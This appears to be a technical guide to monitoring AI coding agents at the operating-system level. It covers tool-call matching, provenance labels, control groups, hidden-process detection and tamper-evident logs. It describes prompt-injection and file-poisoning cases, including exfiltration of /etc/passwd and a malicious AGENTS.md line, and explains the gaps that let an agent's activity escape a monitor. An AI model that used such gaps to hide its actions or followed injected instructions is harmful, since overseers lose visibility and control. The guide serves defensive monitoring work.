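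Identifiers help match processes to tool calls when several agents work at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's traces show the tool calls of a subagent (an agent that another agent starts for part of its task) under the call that started it. Anthropic's software kit also passes a trace identifier from the user's application to the Claude Code process. A harness developer could also put each call's identifier into the shell's environment, a set of values that child processes normally inherit. The collector could then read the identifier whenever a program starts. A program can change these values, so the identifier should support the ancestry record and not replace it.

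### AgentSight

AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, automates much of this matching, but it takes the tool calls from a different record, the traffic between the harness and the model, which contains the calls as the model issued them. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions, where it can copy the text before encryption and after decryption. A supervisor can then see the model's requests even if the harness logs nothing.

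Other probes record program starts, opened files and network connections. An in-kernel filter follows the agent's descendant processes and discards events from unrelated ones. AgentSight then combines three signals: process ancestry, timing, and text matches, where a file name, web address or command in a model response also appears in the arguments of a later system call.

AgentSight's time signal uses a window of 100–500 milliseconds after a model response, which is short for many tool calls. In the worked example, the download program starts 2.1 seconds after the call, so the time signal would miss it and ancestry would have to link it to the call. If a person has to approve a command, even the shell may start too late. Zheng and colleagues don't explain what AgentSight does if the signals disagree.

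Finally, a second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the merged trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. They asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score and flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its task.

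The second model was essential here because the agent issued the harmful command itself, so the matching rules alone would have classified the process as explained. But captured prompts may include the attacker's hidden text, which could mislead the second model as well as the first.

Zheng and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, the second model recognized that a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In the other, AgentSight monitored six coding agents, and its 3,153 merged events showed that the agents sometimes delayed each other by competing for locked files.

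These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues don't report a miss rate or a false-alert rate, and they don't say how the second model scored harmless sessions. A supervisor therefore can't estimate from the paper how many false alerts AgentSight would raise.

The slowdown from AgentSight is easier to judge because two groups have measured it. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues, who developed the competing monitor AgentLoupe, later repeated the comparison on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs instead of three.

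| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead | Overhead measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The average overhead is 2.9% in both tests. Zheng and colleagues claim an overhead of less than 3%, which is true of the average but not of two of their three tasks. The individual figures are uncertain because an agent may take a different number of steps each time. In one of Bao and colleagues' comparisons, compiling was 0.1% faster with a limited version of their monitor than with none. An overhead of a few percent is plausible, but differences between the tasks may be mostly noise.

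There is much less independent evidence about how well the matching works. Bao and colleagues argue that if an agent creates a job that a scheduler runs hours later, AgentSight can't link the job to the agent, because the job falls outside both the process tree and the time window. This follows from the published design, but they don't report running AgentSight on such a job. Cui and colleagues also compare only the design of AgentSight with that of their own monitor.

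AgentSight has changed since the paper. In the documentation for version 1.0.29, Zheng and colleagues say that live recording requires root privileges, although the agent itself can run as a normal user. Some agents include the encryption library in their own program file, where the standard probes don't find it, so the `record` command now searches for it automatically. They also give the figure of less than 3% as processor overhead, though the published experiment measured running time.

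AgentSight can't capture traffic from the Cursor editor through eBPF, so it reads Cursor's own session files. Its live view, `top`, also falls back on session files and periodic process listings when it lacks the necessary privileges. Session files come from the agent's side, so they can't serve as the independent record. A supervisor should check which source AgentSight used before relying on a session that appears to match.

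### Protecting the captured data

Captured model traffic is more sensitive than a list of processes. Zheng and colleagues warn that it can contain prompts, responses, file paths, network destinations and headers. Headers often include the key that gives access to the model provider, and prompts can include any document or password that the agent has read. A supervisor should remove keys before storing the data, limit who can read it and delete it after a fixed period.

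By default, `record` saves its database in the current folder. This may be the agent's working folder, so the supervisor should choose a protected location.

Removing sensitive text can also make arguments impossible to compare. One solution is to store a fingerprint of each parsed argument, calculated with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Equal arguments produce equal fingerprints, so the supervisor can still match them without keeping the text. Someone investigating an alert may need the original text, though, so it can make sense to keep it for a few days under stricter access controls.

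### Measuring the matching

Without published error rates, an operator has to test the matching on its own sessions. A simple test is to copy 100 past sessions, delete one logged shell command from each copy and run the comparison again. Each deletion should leave a shell process with no matching log entry. If the comparison finds all 100, the miss rate for this kind of omission is probably below 3%, because zero misses in *n* independent trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*.

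Reviewers can use the unmodified sessions to measure how much work the method creates. They should count the unexplained processes in each session and record how many turn out to be harmless, and why. If most of them come from one package manager or test suite, a more precise list of expected child processes will help more than a wider time window, which would also match more unrelated processes.

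## Tracing activity that leaves the agent's process tree

Matching by ancestry, time and arguments works only for processes that descend from the harness and start during a logged call. A nightly backup that the user asked for meets neither condition. If the agent writes the backup script, schedules it and exits at 5 p.m., the scheduler starts the script at 2 a.m. as its own child process, nine hours after the last tool call.

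Activity is easier to trace when a process has only been adopted by another parent. An orphaned process goes to its nearest living ancestor that has registered as a "subreaper", according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024), and a process listing shows the subreaper as the parent. But the kernel's fork event recorded the original parent, so a tree built from fork events still leads back to the harness. Adoption breaks the link only if the collector started after the fork or lost the event.

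Programs that the harness never started are harder to trace. Most Linux systems have a service manager, systemd, which starts and supervises background programs. If an agent launches a program with the `systemd-run` command, the program runs in a detached environment with the service manager as its parent, according to the systemd manual. The program's fork event is complete and correct, but the parent it records doesn't lead back to the agent.

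If a later session reads a file that an earlier one wrote, there may be no unusual process. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious content in material that an agent stores and consults later. The planting and the harm usually happen in separate runs. The second run can have a normal process tree and an accurate log, but neither will include the run that wrote the file.

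### Control groups

A control group is a set of processes that Linux manages as a unit. According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), a new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at that moment. If the parent later exits, the child gets a new parent but stays in the group. A supervisor who starts the harness in a dedicated group can therefore find surviving descendants without working out which process started which. The harness has to be in the group from the beginning, because moving it later leaves its existing children behind.

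At the end of a session, the supervisor reads the `populated` value in the group's `cgroup.events` file. A 0 means no process is still running in the group or its subgroups. If the value is 1, the `cgroup.procs` files of the group and its subgroups list the remaining processes. In the earlier example of the test run, the list would contain process 4108, the web server that the tests left running.

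Writing 1 to a cgroup's `cgroup.freeze` file pauses every process in the group, which gives an investigator time to examine them. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` ends them all, including any that are just starting. Killing processes one by one from a list can miss a child that starts in the meantime.

All of this assumes that the agent can't move its processes out of the group. According to Heo, a user without administrative rights can move a process only with write access to the `cgroup.procs` files of both the destination group and the closest group that contains the old and new locations. The supervisor can therefore let the agent organize subgroups inside its own group while the supervisor keeps control of everything above. This restriction doesn't apply to an agent with administrative rights on the host.

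*AgentCgroup* goes one level deeper, using a wrapper around the shell to put each Bash call in a temporary subgroup that is removed when the command exits. The subgroups are meant to control memory and processor use, but a supervisor could also use them to link processes to calls without a time window, even when two identical commands run in parallel. Linux does not allow a group to be removed while it contains a running process, so a failed removal would also reveal a server left running after the command exits.

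However, the wrapper runs on the agent's side, so it deserves the same caution as the agent's log. It also may not work in every container. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on running many agents' sandboxes on shared machines, includes a version of AgentCgroup's controller for comparison. On the path by which commands enter the container, that version could not create a subgroup for each call, so it treated the whole sandbox as one group. The supervisor would then know which session a process belongs to but not which call.

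The agent's control group doesn't include the nightly backup, because the scheduler runs in a different group and its children start there. A service manager can also place a program in a new group without changing its parent process. The program's ancestry then still leads to the agent, so it's worth recording both ancestry and control group.

### Comparing the machine before and after a session

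A supervisor can find work that an agent has scheduled for later by listing everything that could start a program or instruct an agent after the session ends. The supervisor makes the list once before the session and once after it, and examines the differences. This is ordinary system administration, and it needs no kernel programs. The list should include:

- the scheduler's tables for every user account;
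- services and timers, both for the whole system and for individual users;
- triggers that start a service when a file changes or a connection arrives;
- the files that shells and desktop sessions run when they start;
- scripts that version control and build tools run automatically;
- the harness's settings and any files from which agents take instructions.

Fingerprints of the files are enough to detect a change, but copies let the supervisor see what changed. An invented comparison might look like this.

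| Difference | Explanation in the log | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler will run `backup.sh` at 2 a.m. | The user asked for it, and a logged call added it | Accept |
| A database service starts with the machine | A logged call installed the database, but the command doesn't mention a service | Confirm that the package normally adds one |
| An agent instruction file has one new line | None | Read the line before another session starts |

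According to the systemd manual, a program run through `systemd-run` appears in the output of `systemctl list-units` like any other service. If the command sets a timer, only the timer starts immediately, and the service starts when the timer fires. A supervisor who lists only running services would therefore miss a backup scheduled for later that night. Automatically generated names, such as `run-19945.service`, are of little use for comparing services, so the supervisor should compare the commands they run.

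By default, systemd also unloads a temporary service when it finishes successfully, so a service that starts and ends this way within one session will appear in neither inventory. Kernel events can still reveal it, because the `systemd-run` process itself belongs to the agent's tree and its arguments normally include the command.

The supervisor should take the second inventory only after the agent's control group is empty or frozen. Otherwise, a surviving process could add a job afterward. If other people or agents use the same machine, the comparison will include their changes too, which is a good reason to give each agent its own machine or container. Operators who delete the machine after every session can skip most of the inventory, since this also deletes the scheduled jobs. They still have to check what the agent left in shared folders and code repositories.

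An inventory covers only the places it lists. If the agent changes a data file that an existing nightly reporting program reads, it influences the next report. The comparison finds nothing because no job, service or start-up file has changed.

### Marking files as well as processes

Provenance labels, which are marks that pass from process to file to process, can follow this kind of influence. Agent-Warden (Cui et al.) first marks the agent's own process, then uses four rules to determine what else gets the mark.

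1. A new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it after loading a different program.
2. If a marked process writes to an ordinary file, the file gets the mark.
3. If an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. If a marked child process exits, its parent gets the mark.

Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to its inode, the kernel's record of the file, so the mark survives renaming. It adds marks only after an operation succeeds, so a write that the kernel rejects does not add a mark.

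The rules share one piece of arithmetic. Let τ be 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one. Suppose an event passes influence from *u* to *v*. For a write, *u* is the process and *v* is the file; for a read, it is the other way round. The update is

τ_v(new) = τ_v(old) ∨ τ_u(old),

where ∨ means "or". In words, *v* is marked afterwards if it was marked before or if it received influence from something marked. All other values stay the same.

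Cui and colleagues write the update for the whole machine as τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)), where τ(t) is the list of all values at step *t* and C(t) is a matrix with a single 1, in row *u* and column *v*. ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of times and plus. The product has τ_u in position *v* and 0 everywhere else, which gives the update above. Agent-Warden changes one value for each event instead of building the matrix, so the computation per update doesn't grow with the number of files.

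Because this scheme accounts for the order of events, a program that read a file before the agent changed it stays unmarked, which avoids some false links. But no event changes a mark from 1 back to 0.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a prepared scenario in which a monitoring script, unconnected to the agent, reads a file that the agent's script wrote and renamed.

| Step | Event | Rule | Newly marked |
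|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring begins | The agent is marked at the start | Agent, 1001 |
| 1 | The agent starts `agent_task.sh` | 1 | Script, 1002 |
| 2 | The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | 2 | The file |
| 3 | The script starts `mv`, the standard program for renaming files | 1 | `mv`, 1003 |
| 4 | `mv` renames the file to `target_cpuinfo` | The inode keeps its mark | Nothing |
| 5 | The independent script `file_monitor.sh`, 1005, starts `cat`, a program that outputs a file's contents | 1, but the parent is unmarked | Nothing |
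| 6 | `cat` reads `target_cpuinfo` | 3 | `cat`, 1004 |
| 7 | `cat` exits | 4 | `file_monitor.sh`, 1005 |
| 8 | The monitoring script's output goes to `monitor.log` | 2 | `monitor.log` |

At step 6, τ is 1 for the file and 0 for `cat`, so the new value for `cat` is 0 ∨ 1 = 1. Tracing ancestry would have missed this connection, because `cat` descends only from the monitoring script. A search for the original file name would have failed after step 4. The application trace, which Cui and colleagues collected with the logging platform Langfuse, contained the agent's own events but not the independent script's.

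Cui and colleagues ran the scenario 30 times with each of Agent-Warden's two versions on each of two hardware platforms. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs. However, every run used the same scenario, and the expected result was known in advance. The results show that the rules work reliably as written, but not how many real chains Agent-Warden would miss or how many harmless programs it would mark.

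The 0.2–3.5% overhead comes from a stress test that ran 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files. On the faster x86-64 machine, the two versions added 0.2% and 1.1%, with standard deviations larger than either figure. On the slower ARM64 machine, both added 3.5%. An agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less.

Cui and colleagues name several limits of Agent-Warden. It covers ordinary reads and writes but not memory-mapped files, some newer kernel interfaces, or data that programs exchange through pipes and network connections. The marks exist only in memory, so a restart erases them. A memory shortage can also erase them, because the kernel may then discard its records of files not in use. The longest delay in the published test was on the order of a minute. To trace a weekly job, the supervisor would need to store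 the marks on disk, which Cui and colleagues leave to future work.

### One label per model interaction

Agent-Warden's mark shows that an agent influenced a file, but not which request was responsible. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, uses numbered labels to identify the request. Like AgentSight, it copies the traffic between the harness and the model as it passes through the encryption library. When AgentLoupe recognizes a new, independent prompt, it assigns the next number to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the number, and the files they write store it. A process that later opens or executes one of those files takes on its number. AgentLoupe also passes labels through network sockets, so it can follow some communication between programs that doesn't involve a file.

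Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks they built. The first was the hourly scheduled job described earlier. When the scheduler opened and ran the agent's script, the new process inherited the label stored with the file, and so did its network connection. The label linked the scheduled run to the model interaction that had produced the script. The trace had 165 raw log entries from five model interactions.

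In the second attack, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for standing instructions. A later session opened the file and, after an ordinary user request, ran a command the user hadn't asked for. The file's label linked the two sessions, but AgentLoupe did not merge them. It started a new label when the user's prompt arrived and stored a reference to the old one. The unwanted command carries the label of a harmless prompt, so an investigator has to follow the reference to find the session that planted the instruction.

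On three Claude Code tasks, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the running time for understanding a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling. With labelling switched off, the overhead was 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. Labelling seems to cause most of the overhead, especially for compiling, which makes many system calls.

Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or misses a link. They call the association "definitive", which is too strong, because a label shows only that a process opened a file the agent had written. The process may not have read the contents, and even if it did, they may not have changed what it did. A language model analysed both traces and gave confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90, but these are its own estimates, not measured accuracy.

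Labels also can't lead to an origin that the monitor never recorded. Cai and colleagues point out that an attacker sometimes edits a document in an agent's knowledge base without going through the agent. For such incidents, they built Origin, which searches an application's source code for the function call that brought in the malicious content. Origin identified the right call in all eight incidents they studied, and developers can use that result to decide what to log in future. But Cai and colleagues designed Origin for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, and they exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses the next step.

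### Over-marking

Suppose an agent corrects one line in a configuration file that many programs share. Over the next hour, 20 programs read the file, and Agent-Warden's third rule marks all of them, though the change may matter to only one. If each program writes three files, the second rule marks 60 more files. As the programs exit, the fourth rule marks whatever started them, probably including the user's own terminal, and every command the user types there afterward inherits the mark. By evening, most of the machine could be marked, and the mark would no longer help anyone find the agent's work.

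The fourth rule can also mark the wrong process. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that when an orphaned process exits, Agent-Warden may mark the process that adopted it, such as systemd, instead of the one that started it. Every service that systemd starts afterwards would then inherit the mark under the first rule. Anyone who uses these rules should exempt the service manager from the fourth rule.

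Security researchers met this problem, which they call dependence explosion, long before AI agents. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar) gives the example of `.bash_history`, where Bash stores past commands. Many shells read and write this file, so simple tracing rules treat every new shell as dependent on all the earlier ones. In a simulated ransomware attack, tracing the effects of a single malicious program led to tens of thousands of processes, files and connections.

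Investigators can't work with results this large. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted a graph with about 10 to 100 connections, but such tracing can produce graphs with more than a million. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists dependence explosion as a recurring challenge, particularly for long-running programs, which include harnesses that stay open all day.

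### Expiry, exclusions and fresh labels

Expiry removes or weakens a mark after some time. MORSE, a system by Hossain and colleagues, uses a version of this. Every process and file has a trust score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as suspicious. If a normally harmless program reads suspicious data, its score drops and then recovers towards 0.75, covering half the remaining distance every 0.25 seconds. A program that falls to 0.15 is at 0.45 after 0.25 seconds and at 0.60 after 0.5 seconds, so the files it writes from then on no longer count as suspicious. MORSE also raises the score a little whenever a harmless program passes data on.

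Together, the two measures cut the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4 and the size of the graphs by a factor of about 35 on recordings of simulated attacks from government-sponsored exercises. Hossain and colleagues found no missed attacks at their chosen settings, but some appeared when they made either effect too strong. They also don't let the score recover for programs they already suspect, because an attacker who controls a program can make it wait until the score recovers.

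These settings would be risky for an AI agent. Hossain and colleagues chose the quarter-second because malicious input that exploits a flaw in a program usually succeeds or fails within 50 to 200 milliseconds. A language model can act on an instruction ten minutes after reading it. With MORSE's settings, the harness would have counted as harmless again long before then. A supervisor could let marks expire on unrelated programs that read an agent's file, but should keep them on agents and on anything that runs the file as code.

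In MORSE, the scores of processes recover over time but those of files don't, so a scheduled script keeps its low score until the scheduler runs it. If marks on files expired after a day, the supervisor could no longer link any weekly job to the agent.

Exclusions stop certain files or programs from passing marks on. AgentLoupe lets its users set both exclusions and an expiry time. Excluding `.bash_history` and a few shared logs would remove many false links, but the files that create the most links are often important. For example, every session in a project may read `AGENTS.md`, so it can create many links, but excluding it would have hidden the link in Bao and colleagues' second attack. Files that contain commands, scheduled jobs or instructions for agents should never be excluded. The supervisor can still record who wrote to excluded files.

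Giving each prompt a new label divides a long-running harness's activity into short pieces, so a file written at 9 a.m. doesn't appear to depend on everything the agent read the day before. But a chain of influence can then extend over several labels, and an investigator who searches for only one may blame the user's harmless prompt for a command that came from a poisoned file. Following every reference between labels makes too many events look related again, since 200 later prompts may all refer to the session that last edited `AGENTS.md`. It's usually better to start from the suspicious action and follow references backwards one at a time.

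The supervisor doesn't have to settle every expiry and exclusion rule in advance. Agent-Warden sends every link to a collector as it occurs, and AgentLoupe records even the transfers it blocks. If the supervisor stores these links unfiltered, an investigator can apply the rules while viewing them and relax the rules when a trail ends too early. MORSE took an average of 69 milliseconds to generate a graph, so trying several settings is practical. Kernel labels can then follow stricter rules without making the stored record less complete.

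## Checking for hidden processes and for gaps in the log

Control groups, inventories and provenance labels all depend on records that may have gaps. The machine's process listing may be missing a running process, and the log may be missing an entry. A supervisor can look for either gap by comparing two records of the same activity, provided the suspect software can influence only one of them.

### Two inventories of the same moment

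The usual way to find hidden processes is cross-view comparison. The supervisor lists the running processes with an ordinary tool such as `ps`, then lists them again from a lower-level source, such as the kernel's data. Any process that appears only in the lower-level list may be hidden. If `ps` shows the harness (4100) and its shell (4101), but the kernel's data also contains process 4108, the supervisor has to find out why `ps` didn't show it.

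A process may be missing from one list for a harmless reason. An administrator can configure Linux to show users only their own processes, and a listing made inside a container omits processes outside it. The supervisor should therefore run `ps` with administrative rights and make sure that both lists cover the same part of the machine.

This differs from the before-and-after inventory of scheduled jobs, which compares one machine at two times. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) calls that a cross-time comparison. It finds unwanted software whether or not it is hidden, but it also picks up many legitimate changes that someone has to filter out. A cross-view comparison finds only hidden software, and it produces few false alarms because legitimate programs rarely hide.

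Wang and colleagues tested GhostBuster, their tool for Windows, on 12 real programs that hid files, settings, processes or program components. The programs included rootkits (software that conceals an intruder's presence), a keystroke recorder and commercial file hiders. GhostBuster exposed all 12 without a list of known hiding methods, because it looks for the difference that hiding creates between the two inventories.

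Four of the 12 programs hid processes. A comparison with the kernel's list of active processes exposed three of these programs. The fourth, FU, had also altered that kernel list, so GhostBuster found it only in an advanced mode that reads a different kernel structure. Two matching lists are therefore weak evidence that no process is hidden if the same software could have changed both.

Comparing processes and program components took one to five seconds and produced no false alarms in Wang and colleagues' tests. Comparing files took 30 seconds to seven minutes on seven machines and 38 minutes on an eighth, which had a much fuller disk. These times come from computers of the early 2000s, but checking processes should still be much faster than checking files.

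GhostBuster can also restart the machine from a clean CD and examine the disk while the suspect software isn't running. This method is harder to interfere with, but more time passes between the two scans. It produced seven false differences on one machine and at most two on each of the others, mostly log files that had changed during the restart. When Wang and colleagues shut down a virtual machine and examined its disk from the host, there were no false differences, because nothing could change the disk between the scans. An operator who runs agents in virtual machines can do the same at the end of a session.

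Some software hides only from particular tools, such as the Windows Task Manager, so a comparison based on a different listing tool would not detect it. Wang and colleagues addressed this by running the comparison from inside every running process, including Task Manager. A simpler precaution is to make the ordinary list with the tool that administrators use every day.

Cross-view comparison also can't find activity that has no process of its own. Wang and colleagues exclude code that runs inside an existing process, since that process appears normally in both lists. An agent's harness could therefore do unlogged work itself without adding anything to either list. The supervisor would need the harness's file and network events to find that work.

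### Looking into a virtual machine from its host

If an agent runs in a virtual machine, the host can make the lower-level list of processes without relying on any program inside the virtual machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, built a monitor called Livewire that works this way.

The host can access the virtual machine's memory and processor registers, but this raw data isn't labelled as processes. Livewire therefore includes an interpreter that uses the Linux kernel's data layout to find the process list in memory and translate it into names and numbers. Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted the interpreter from `crash`, a tool for examining a kernel's memory after a failure.

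One of Livewire's checks, the lie detector, logs in to the virtual machine through a remote shell and runs `ps` and two commands that show network settings and connections. It then reads the same facts directly from the machine's memory and reports any conflict. The check can detect a false answer whether it comes from an altered `ps`, a shared library or the kernel.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire on publicly available attack tools and report the results for fewer than ten of them. The lie detector worked well on the rootkits, all of which could hide processes. They had worried that the two views would come from slightly different moments, but this caused no false alarms in their tests. But they don't describe the machine as especially busy, so the result may not hold when an agent is compiling software.

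Livewire's interpreter needs a description of the exact kernel inside the virtual machine. If the kernel's data no longer fits that description, the interpreter may produce a wrong list or fail. An intruder could cause such a mismatch, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything they read from the virtual machine as potentially misleading or harmful to the monitor. They recommend running the interpreter separately with few privileges. An ordinary kernel update could also cause a mismatch, so an operator should test the interpreter after every update.

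### Why busy machines produce false differences

The two process listings rarely happen at exactly the same moment. Suppose that ten processes start every second and that the lower-level listing comes 0.2 seconds after the ordinary one. About two processes will start between the listings. If each lives longer than 0.2 seconds, they will appear only in the lower-level listing, just as hidden processes would.

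A supervisor can remove such cases by making a lower-level list, an ordinary list and a second lower-level list in quick succession. A process that appears in both lower-level lists with the same PID and start time was running throughout, so it should also appear in the ordinary list. The two new processes are missing from the first list, so the supervisor can ignore them. If a process fails this check several times in a row, a timing error is unlikely to be the cause.

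The check ignores any process that ends before the last listing. This matters little if the supervisor also has kernel events, which record short-lived processes much better than listings do. Intruders also have less reason to hide a process that is unlikely to appear in a listing anyway, as Jones, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2008) note in *VMM-based Hidden Process Detection and Identification using Lycosid*.

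Lycosid, the monitor that Jones and colleagues built, runs at the level of the virtual machine's host. It infers processes from how the operating system inside manages memory, since each process normally has its own address space. It therefore needs no description of the kernel's data, and one version worked with both Windows and Linux. However, it can't match individual processes between lists, because its process numbers have no known relation to the PIDs inside the virtual machine.

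Lycosid can still compare the lengths of the lists. Let *T* be the number of processes it counts from outside and *U* the number an ordinary listing shows inside. On a busy machine without hidden processes, five successive values of *T* − *U* might be 2, −1, 0, −2 and 1, which average 0. One long-lived hidden process adds 1 to every value, so the series becomes 3, 0, 1, −1 and 2, and the average rises to 1.

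Five values would be too few for a reliable conclusion. Lycosid takes about one pair of counts a second and uses up to the latest 600 pairs. About once a minute, it applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which estimates how likely such large positive differences would be if *T* were not larger than *U*. It raises an alarm if this probability is below two in a million. At one test a minute, the expected number of false alarms is about one a year (525,600 tests × 0.000002).

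Jones and colleagues hid one process while others started and ended at rates of up to 100 a second. They ran ten trials at each rate on Windows and on Linux. Lycosid detected the hidden process every time, though it needed several minutes under the heaviest loads. That delay would be acceptable for a process that runs for days but not for one that runs only during a short agent session.

The evidence for the low false-alarm rate is weaker. Jones and colleagues ran Lycosid for about 11 hours on a very busy Windows system with no hidden processes, and it raised no false alarms. At 95% confidence, that result alone rules out only rates above about six a day. The estimate of one a year therefore depends on the assumptions behind the statistical test.

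Timing errors also don't always average out. Lycosid recorded new processes slightly before Windows reported them and slightly after Linux did. Under heavy load, these differences biased its estimates of the number of hidden processes in opposite directions on the two systems. Anyone who compares counts should therefore measure how much the counts normally differ on the same system under a realistic load.

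### Finding the hidden process

Once Lycosid has detected a hidden process, it uses processor time to identify it. It takes the total time used by all processes, as measured from outside the system, and subtracts the total that the system reports. The difference, *H*, is the time used by hidden processes.

In this invented example, Lycosid measures three processes from outside during three intervals. All times are in milliseconds.

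| Interval | Process A | Process B | Process C | Total reported inside | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 350 | 400 | 350 |

*H* equals C's time in every interval, so C is the hidden process. Real measurements contain errors and many more processes. Lycosid therefore fits the equation

*H* = β₁*V*₁ + β₂*V*₂ + … + βₙ*V*ₙ,

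where *V*ⱼ is the processor time of process *j* as measured from outside. The coefficient βⱼ should be close to 1 for a hidden process and close to 0 for any other.

Lycosid can identify a hidden process only if the process uses enough processor time. In one series of trials, the hidden process was one of ten and slept for half a second on average between periods of activity. When it was active for 25 milliseconds at a time, Lycosid identified it in nine of ten trials. At 2.5 milliseconds, Lycosid never identified it, though it still detected that something was hidden. Lycosid can then force every process to use more processor time for a while, and with this method it identified the hidden process in all ten trials at 2.5 milliseconds. But the method slows down everything in the virtual machine, so Jones and colleagues use it only when ordinary measurement fails.

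Lycosid's detection added 0.7% to the time needed to compile a program and 5.3% in a test that did little except create processes. On Linux, Jones and colleagues only simulated hiding, by removing a process from the output of their own listing tool. The Linux trials are good evidence that the statistics work but provide little evidence of how Lycosid performs against real hiding software. An operator can safely test a cross-view comparison the same way, since the method requires no change to the kernel.

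The three-list check is the better choice for most agents because it is simpler, gives a result within seconds and identifies the process directly. It makes sense to run it before a session ends, and every few minutes on machines that stay in use. Lycosid's method is more useful if the host can't interpret the kernel's data, for instance because customers bring their own operating systems.

### Missing numbers and silent collectors

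The supervisor can look for gaps in the log in a similar way, by comparing what a collector sent with what the receiving machine has. If the collector numbers its entries and the receiver has 410, 411 and 413, then entry 412 is missing. Each number should include an identifier for the collector's current run, because otherwise a restart at 1 looks like a large gap or a set of duplicates.

Sequence numbers don't show whether entries are missing from the end of a log. If the collector stops after sending entry 413, the receiver still has an unbroken series. An agent waiting for a user's reply may also produce no entries for an hour, so a pause in the log doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.

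Heartbeats solve this problem. A heartbeat is a short message that the collector sends at fixed intervals, even if nothing has happened. It should contain the time, the number of the latest entry and the count of lost events. If a heartbeat gives 415 as the latest number and the receiver has entries only up to 413, entries 414 and 415 are missing or late.

If the collector sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the receiver raises an alarm after three missed heartbeats, the supervisor will learn of a stopped collector 20 to 30 seconds after it stops. Allowing fewer missed heartbeats would shorten this delay, but brief network faults would then also raise alarms. On a laptop, the receiver has to allow for sleep, when neither the collector nor the agent runs.

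If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator can also pause it until the monitor works again. Garfinkel and Rosenblum list this as one advantage of monitoring from the host. Pausing is a sensible default for agents with access to important systems, though a faulty monitor would then interrupt their work.

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the collector that sends heartbeats is running. The collector could lose its connection to the kernel hooks and still send a heartbeat every ten seconds, so the supervisor should also check that real events arrive.

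### Copying entries to another machine

Numbers and heartbeats are most useful if each entry leaves the agent's machine immediately. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a method for protecting logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. Their earlier description of it, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains that the method is unnecessary if a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, because the untrusted machine can then send every entry there as it occurs.

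Without such a connection, an intruder could destroy any entries recorded since the last copy, so a collector that sends its entries once a minute puts up to a minute of records at risk. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as an engineering choice and say that a machine more likely to be attacked should send its entries more often.

The receiving machine also has to protect the copy. The collector's credentials should allow it to add entries but not to change or delete them. Otherwise, anyone who obtains the credentials can remove the copy as well as the original. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it, which requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disk or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

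Most agents need a network connection to reach their model, so immediate copying should be practical for them. The methods in the next two parts matter more for agents that work offline and for operators who have to prove to someone else that they haven't changed the log.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. With a good function, even a small change to the data gives a different value, and nobody can practically find other data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash:

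*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*. A change to one entry therefore affects every later hash.

A toy function makes the calculation easy to follow. Each entry's content is a number. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0. This function would be useless for security, but the steps are the same as with a real one.

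| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent edits a file | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. The agent sends an email | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, remainder 32 | 32 |
| 3. The agent runs the tests | 30 | 7 × 32 + 30 = 254, remainder 60 | 60 |

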